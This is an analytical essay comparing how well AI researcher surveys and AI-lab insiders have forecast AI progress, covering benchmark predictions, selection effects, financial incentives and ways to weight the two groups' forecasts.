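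The panel also underestimated progress in programming and mathematics. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from programming competitions, the median expert predicted a score of 14%, but a model has scored 33%. In 2025, only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the hardest tier saturated.

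In another 2026 report, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This conclusion deserves some weight because the institute chose the experts and wrote the questions. But it concerns benchmarks, and an expert who greatly underestimates progress on them could still be right that they are a poor guide to whether AI can do whole jobs.

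### Forecasts by insiders

No one has asked lab insiders a fixed list of questions and checked their answers ten years later. Their track record consists of remarks that journalists or the forecasters themselves chose to remember, so it probably contains too many spectacular hits and misses.

The oldest well-known example comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon was a university professor and the field was very different then, so his mistake is weak evidence about today's companies, but it does show that people who work on a technology can still misjudge it by decades.

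In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. By that September, people were still writing much of the code for software in general. In October 2025, Amodei said that the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with.

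Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was more than 80%. The two statements are compatible only if the true share was well above 80% or the company counted differently. Even on the favourable reading, "essentially all" was late at Anthropic, where it should have come true first. Amodei was still closer than someone who expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers, since he seems to have been off by months at Anthropic and perhaps by a few years elsewhere.

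OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an AI research intern by September 2026, but it set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements itself. The goal had no required success rate, so an outsider could not have declared it missed. A company's own target is also easier to meet than a forecast about the world, because the company can direct money and staff towards it.

Forecasters with experience inside a lab have published more detailed predictions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a year-by-year story of AI progress up to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he judged that reality had followed the story more closely than he had expected. His interviewer agreed, noting that he foresaw training runs costing more than $100 million and enough revenue in 2023 to pay for them. He also foresaw the American restrictions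 on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors graded their next scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, and found that progress had run at roughly 65 to 75% of the pace they predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between late 2028 and spring 2029. The ratio may not hold, because most of the scenario's dramatic events depend on an acceleration that begins once AI does AI research, and the graded period came before that.

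That error is small compared with the survey's 25-year error on the Putnam competition, but a three-year scenario cannot be wrong by 25 years after only one. It is fairer to compare forecasts over similar periods. Over a year or two, insiders have tended to expect things somewhat too early, and the institute's experts and the 2022 ESPAI respondents too late.

Even this comparison rests on a handful of insider statements, most of which give no probability. A forecaster who says that something "will" happen within a year could mean 95% or 55%, and a miss is much worse at 95%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by assigning about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year to five tasks and about 20% to five harder ones. If these probabilities are well calibrated, about four of the first five tasks and one of the second five should succeed. But the author did the scoring,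 with a lot of help from two AI models, so it was not independent.

### From short tasks to whole occupations

Even if the 2016 respondents had been right about every task they expected AI to do by 2026, that would be weak evidence for their forecast about a job they placed around 2100. Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades, and found none either way.

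Respondents seem to have treated AI milestones and human-level AI as separate subjects. In their 2019 sample, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's dates for milestones and their date for human-level AI. Each respondent dated only three milestones, so the test could easily have missed a weak connection. But if the connection is weak, accurate milestone forecasts are a poor reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI.

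Counting each success separately also overstates the evidence, because the milestones are not independent. ChatGPT met five of them, so respondents' single mistake about language models was counted five times. The 32 milestones may amount to fewer than a dozen separate tests.

Errors also tend to be larger for more distant forecasts. An error by a factor of 1.5 is four years on a forecast of eight years and 40 on a forecast of 80. The Putnam forecast overestimated the wait by a factor of about 3.7, but it cannot show how the typical long-range forecast will turn out, because among tasks with distant forecast dates, only those achieved early can have been achieved by now. It would therefore not be sensible to apply the same factor to the European respondents' 80 years for AI researchers, which would reduce the wait to about 22 years and bring the date to 2038.

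Grace and colleagues gave a more hopeful argument in 2017. They wrote that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that progress in computer hardware, solar energy and several other technologies has been remarkably regular over long periods, and that averaging many people's predictions usually improves them. They also cited contrary evidence from a long study of political forecasts, in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. Both points seem to apply to the institute's panel on task length, which had a regular trend to extrapolate but whose median expert chose the slower version of it.

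Neither group has a usable record of forecasting when whole occupations will be automated. Simon's forecast about all work failed, but it was only one person's forecast. The earliest date ESPAI respondents gave for any job was 2027, for truck drivers in the 2016 survey, and it has not yet come. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and this lack is greatest for occupations.

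Scoring these forecasts will require someone to decide when a job has become fully automatable, even after the forecast dates have passed. Employment figures would not settle the question, because a company might dismiss its drivers while remote operators still did the hard parts. Levermore and his readers could not agree whether ChatGPT wrote a good school essay, even though a few teachers could have graded it in an afternoon. Judging whether machines do research better and more cheaply than AI researchers would require comparing them on every part of the job over months or years. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this difficulty by asking when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. That gives the question a clear answer, but the panelists have to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology.

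The respondents gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automated by 2027. That forecast is equally consistent with either outcome, so even a clear result in 2027 would be little evidence of their skill.

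## What each group knows, who is in it and what it stands to gain

ESPAI respondents and lab insiders have no track record of predicting when whole jobs will be automated, so readers have to judge them by other things, such as what they know, how they came to be in their group and whether they gain from giving an early or a late date.

### Inside information

Lab insiders can use new models months before the public does. They also see failed experiments, internal measurements and plans for more computing power.

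This lead explains only a small part of the gap between the forecasts. An insider who sees models a year early but otherwise reasons like an outsider should give a date about a year earlier. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Jack Clark's date for a 50% chance of a model that builds its successor is at least 25 years earlier than the survey's date for automating AI researchers.

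Insiders might also know that progress is faster than it looks from outside. If AI systems have to get from four-hour tasks to tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two working years, they need ten doublings in task length. Those would take almost six years at seven months each and a little over three years at four months each, a difference of only two and a half years. Inside information could matter much more if it revealed something that no trend captures, such as a model that had begun to choose good research questions, and outsiders can't rule that out.

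A large survey of insiders also suggests that access to new models is not the main source of disagreement. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 American adults, surveyed in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. About a quarter of each group thought existing AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do research autonomously by 2027, compared with 38% of the adults. TecnoAndroid argues that if unreleased models explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about the present.

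This argument is suggestive at best. Most American adults know little about how scientists work, so their agreement with the staff about the present may be a coincidence. They are also a poor substitute for AI researchers. In 2023, ESPAI respondents predicted that AI would be able to do a similar task, running a machine-learning study and writing the paper, by 2042, but nobody asked them whether it already could. Asking researchers inside and outside the companies both questions would be a much better test.

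Even these staff do not clearly predict that the AI researcher's job will be fully automated. IT之家 reports that the median staff member expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. The remaining 5% might keep researchers in their jobs. According to NDTV, 95% of the staff also expected Anthropic to employ more people a year later.

Insiders can know surprisingly little about automated research. The staff survey behind Anthropic's earlier risk report covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic relied on the survey because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

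ESPAI respondents work on many kinds of AI, which is an advantage if the field still needs an idea from outside today's language models. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52% thought artificial general intelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough. People spread across the field may be better judges of whether such an idea is close, though breakthroughs are hard for anyone to predict.

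In 2023 only 7.6% of the AI researchers surveyed said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or something similar would arrive. Experience does not seem to make up for this. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's HLMI forecasts and either their years in the field or how often others cited their work, although each comparison covered only about 200 people.

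The respondents' information also goes out of date quickly. Portfolio notes that the 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. The forecast date for HLMI has shifted by years between recent rounds, so the same people might give quite different answers now.

### Who answers and who joins

Grace and colleagues checked whom the 2023 survey had missed by looking up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely.

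People with an undergraduate degree from Asia responded at a lower rate than average. They gave about 39% of the HLMI answers and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they had responded at the average rate, they would have given about 46% of the answers, and the average date would have been less than a year earlier.

The corresponding figures for industry are not available, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that 30% of the people who did not respond worked in industry, which would make the share among respondents about 18%, and that industry researchers expected automation 20 years earlier than academics. Correcting their share would move the average date about two years earlier. Non-response by industry researchers probably makes the survey's dates too late, but the difference of opinion would have to be far larger to bring them close to the insiders' dates.

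AI Impacts never invited researchers who had not published at its chosen venues, so comparing respondents with non-respondents can't show what those people think. This probably affects the leading companies most, as the 2024 survey report also suggests. But there are few such people. If lab insiders made up 5% of the field and gave some event a 50% chance where everyone else gave it 5%, including all of them would raise the average only to about 7%. A perfectly representative survey could therefore still produce a late date, because it would count insiders' answers the same as everyone else's even though insiders may know more.

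Strong opinions may also affect who responds. Grace thinks people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents in 2023 had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% about when such machines might arrive. These low figures suggest that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but they also mean that most respondents had not examined the question closely.

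Selection into the companies is harder to measure. But company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested that strong believers in AI move from universities to the labs, and the Anthropic survey is consistent with this. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of American adults thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with no more than 2% at Anthropic for any task. Someone who thinks AI will never do these tasks has little reason to apply for a job there.

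In the same survey, American workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, on average. The figure was 33% among those in computing, engineering and science, and 40% among people in those fields who regularly used AI. Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Similar work and regular AI use therefore account for roughly 12 of the 47 percentage points between American workers and Anthropic's staff. The other 35 points could come from better tools, the kind of person who joins the company, colleagues' beliefs or financial interest.

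Sacher and colleagues surveyed the staff only once, so they cannot separate these explanations. A company could separate them by asking employees for forecasts on their first day, a year later and after they left. If new employees already gave early dates, selection would be the likely cause. If their dates moved earlier during the first year, they would have either learned something or picked up their colleagues' opinions. To tell which, researchers could show the company's internal evidence to outsiders and see whether their forecasts moved as far.

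### Money and reputation

A forecast that very capable AI will arrive soon can be worth a great deal to an AI company, because investors pay more for its shares if they expect it to have such systems soon. A higher share price helps the company when it raises money or prepares to list on a stock exchange, and makes employees who own shares richer. Executives' public statements deserve the most suspicion on this count because investors hear them. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei's prediction of AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

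Academics may have reasons to prefer late dates. Someone who has spent twenty years on an alternative to language models stands to gain if language models soon reach a limit. Professors can also lose standing by sounding credulous, as some of Field and colleagues' interviewees said. But these incentives are small compared with a large shareholding, and there is no direct evidence that they affected anyone's answers in ESPAI.

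Some critics suspect AI Impacts of bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that the results were alarmist because of how the questions were worded and who funded the group. Some of its funders are associated with effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about dangerous AI. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The suspected bias would not explain the late forecast for AI researchers, since a group that wanted to alarm people would be unlikely to report that AI researchers' jobs were safe until the second half of the century or later.

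Several insiders have spoken against their employers' apparent interests. Amodei has called for legal limits on the pace of development. These would cost Anthropic money but would also restrain its competitors. Jacob Coxon, who researched training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Scripps News.

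These statements are hard to explain as marketing, especially Coxon's, since he also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. They are good evidence that some insiders sincerely expect very powerful AI soon, but weaker evidence that those insiders are right. People who resign over a belief usually hold it more strongly than their colleagues, and they formed it in the same environment. Former employees also disagree with one another. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized predictions of extinction by telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

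People who build AI may also be biased without any financial motive. Herbert Lin of Stanford University suggested in the same article that making a computer do something new is such a profound experience that it can mislead people into expecting unlimited progress. But ESPAI respondents build AI systems too, so this bias would also shorten their forecasts. It could explain the difference between the groups only if it were stronger among people who work with the most capable models.

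Early forecasts are also common among people with no obvious stake in an AI company. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. Some of those forecasters may own shares in AI companies or believe what the companies tell them, but share ownership is clearly not the only reason people expect rapid progress.

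Someone's testimony should carry less weight if they have a motive for giving it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a listener sees a 20% chance that AI research will be automated by a certain year. An unbiased insider would predict it 90% of the time if it were going to happen and 30% of the time if it were not, so hearing that prediction should raise the listener's estimate to 43%. If owning shares and having enthusiastic colleagues led the insider to predict it 80% of the time even when it was not going to happen, the same prediction should raise the estimate only to 22%.

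The biased prediction provides almost no evidence for early automation here, but it isn't evidence against it either. It would be only if insiders were more likely to predict early automation when it was not coming than when it was, and nobody has given a reason to think that. A motive also has no bearing on evidence that others can check. Clark based his forecast mostly on public papers, and his owning shares does not change how well they support it.

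### Combining the two forecasts

A reader who trusts neither group completely can take a weighted average. Suppose survey respondents give an event a 5% chance by some year, and insiders give the same event a 50% chance. If the insiders' forecast gets a weight w between 0 and 1, the combined chance in percent is

5 × (1 − w) + 50 × w = 5 + 45w

| Weight on the insiders | Combined chance |
|---|---|
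| 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 16.25% |
| 0.50 | 27.5% |
| 0.75 | 38.75% |

All the inputs are illustrative. With them, a reader who gives insiders a weight of only one quarter would still think the event more than three times as likely as the respondents do, and one who gives them three quarters would still think it will probably not happen by that year. People who disagree sharply about whom to trust may therefore disagree less about the event than the original forecasts suggest.

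Choosing the weight is the hard part, and it would be a mistake to base it on how many people are in each group. Averaging many opinions removes errors that differ from person to person, because some guesses are too high and others too low. It doesn't remove errors that people share, for example because they have all read the same papers or watched the same product fail. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, n opinions are worth only as much as

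n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.3, a thousand respondents count as about 3 independent people. With r at 0.5, which might suit a group of close colleagues, 25 insiders count as about 2. However many more people join, the total can never exceed 1/r.

Weighting by headcount would give the 25 insiders a weight of 0.02 and produce a combined chance of about 6%. Weighting by the number of independent opinions would raise their weight to 0.37 and the combined chance to about 21%. Both correlations are again invented, and the calculation assumes that an independent insider is exactly as reliable as an independent respondent and that the two groups do not share errors.

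Agreement within a group does not show how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Anthropic's staff may agree that AI will be able to do nearly everything because they share a mistake or because it is true. Measuring the correlation would take a long series of forecasts with known outcomes.

How much weight each group's forecasts deserve also depends on the question. Insiders know about unreleased systems and planned training runs, so their forecasts for the next year or two deserve more weight. That knowledge helps much less in predicting whether some part of an AI researcher's job will still need a person in 2050. Averaging the forecasts makes sense only if both groups are forecasting the same event, which rules out combining OpenAI's target with the survey's date for automating the whole job.

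### Whom to trust

Survey respondents are numerous, mostly have little money at stake and did not volunteer because of their views, all of which are reasons to trust them. But their answers change a great deal with the wording of the question, and a larger sample does not remove that error.

People who trust insiders more argue that lab staff can see what everyone else has to guess. If AI systems start to do the hardest parts of research, lab staff will know first. That is a good reason to listen to their reports of what a system has done, but a weaker reason to trust their predictions, because colleagues with the same evidence often reach very different conclusions, as Sarma et al. point out.

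Trained forecasters have practice with probabilities and usually have no stake in the result. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Skill at general forecasting evidently does not make people expect slow progress. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a few years, not on distant ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

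The last option is to rely on trends instead of opinions. Sarma and colleagues think some trends are informative, since spending on computing power follows from the economics of hardware and from large investments by people risking their own money. A trend has no financial stake or reputation, but the person extrapolating it has to choose what to measure and what level would mean a machine can do the job, and those choices can matter more than the data. Grace and colleagues list formal models whose median dates for human-level or transformative AI range from 2052 to beyond 3000, while Sarma and colleagues report that newer models based on computing power point to the 2030s. Setting the threshold is especially difficult for the job of AI researcher, because nobody has shown what length of task or test score would mean that a machine could do the whole job.
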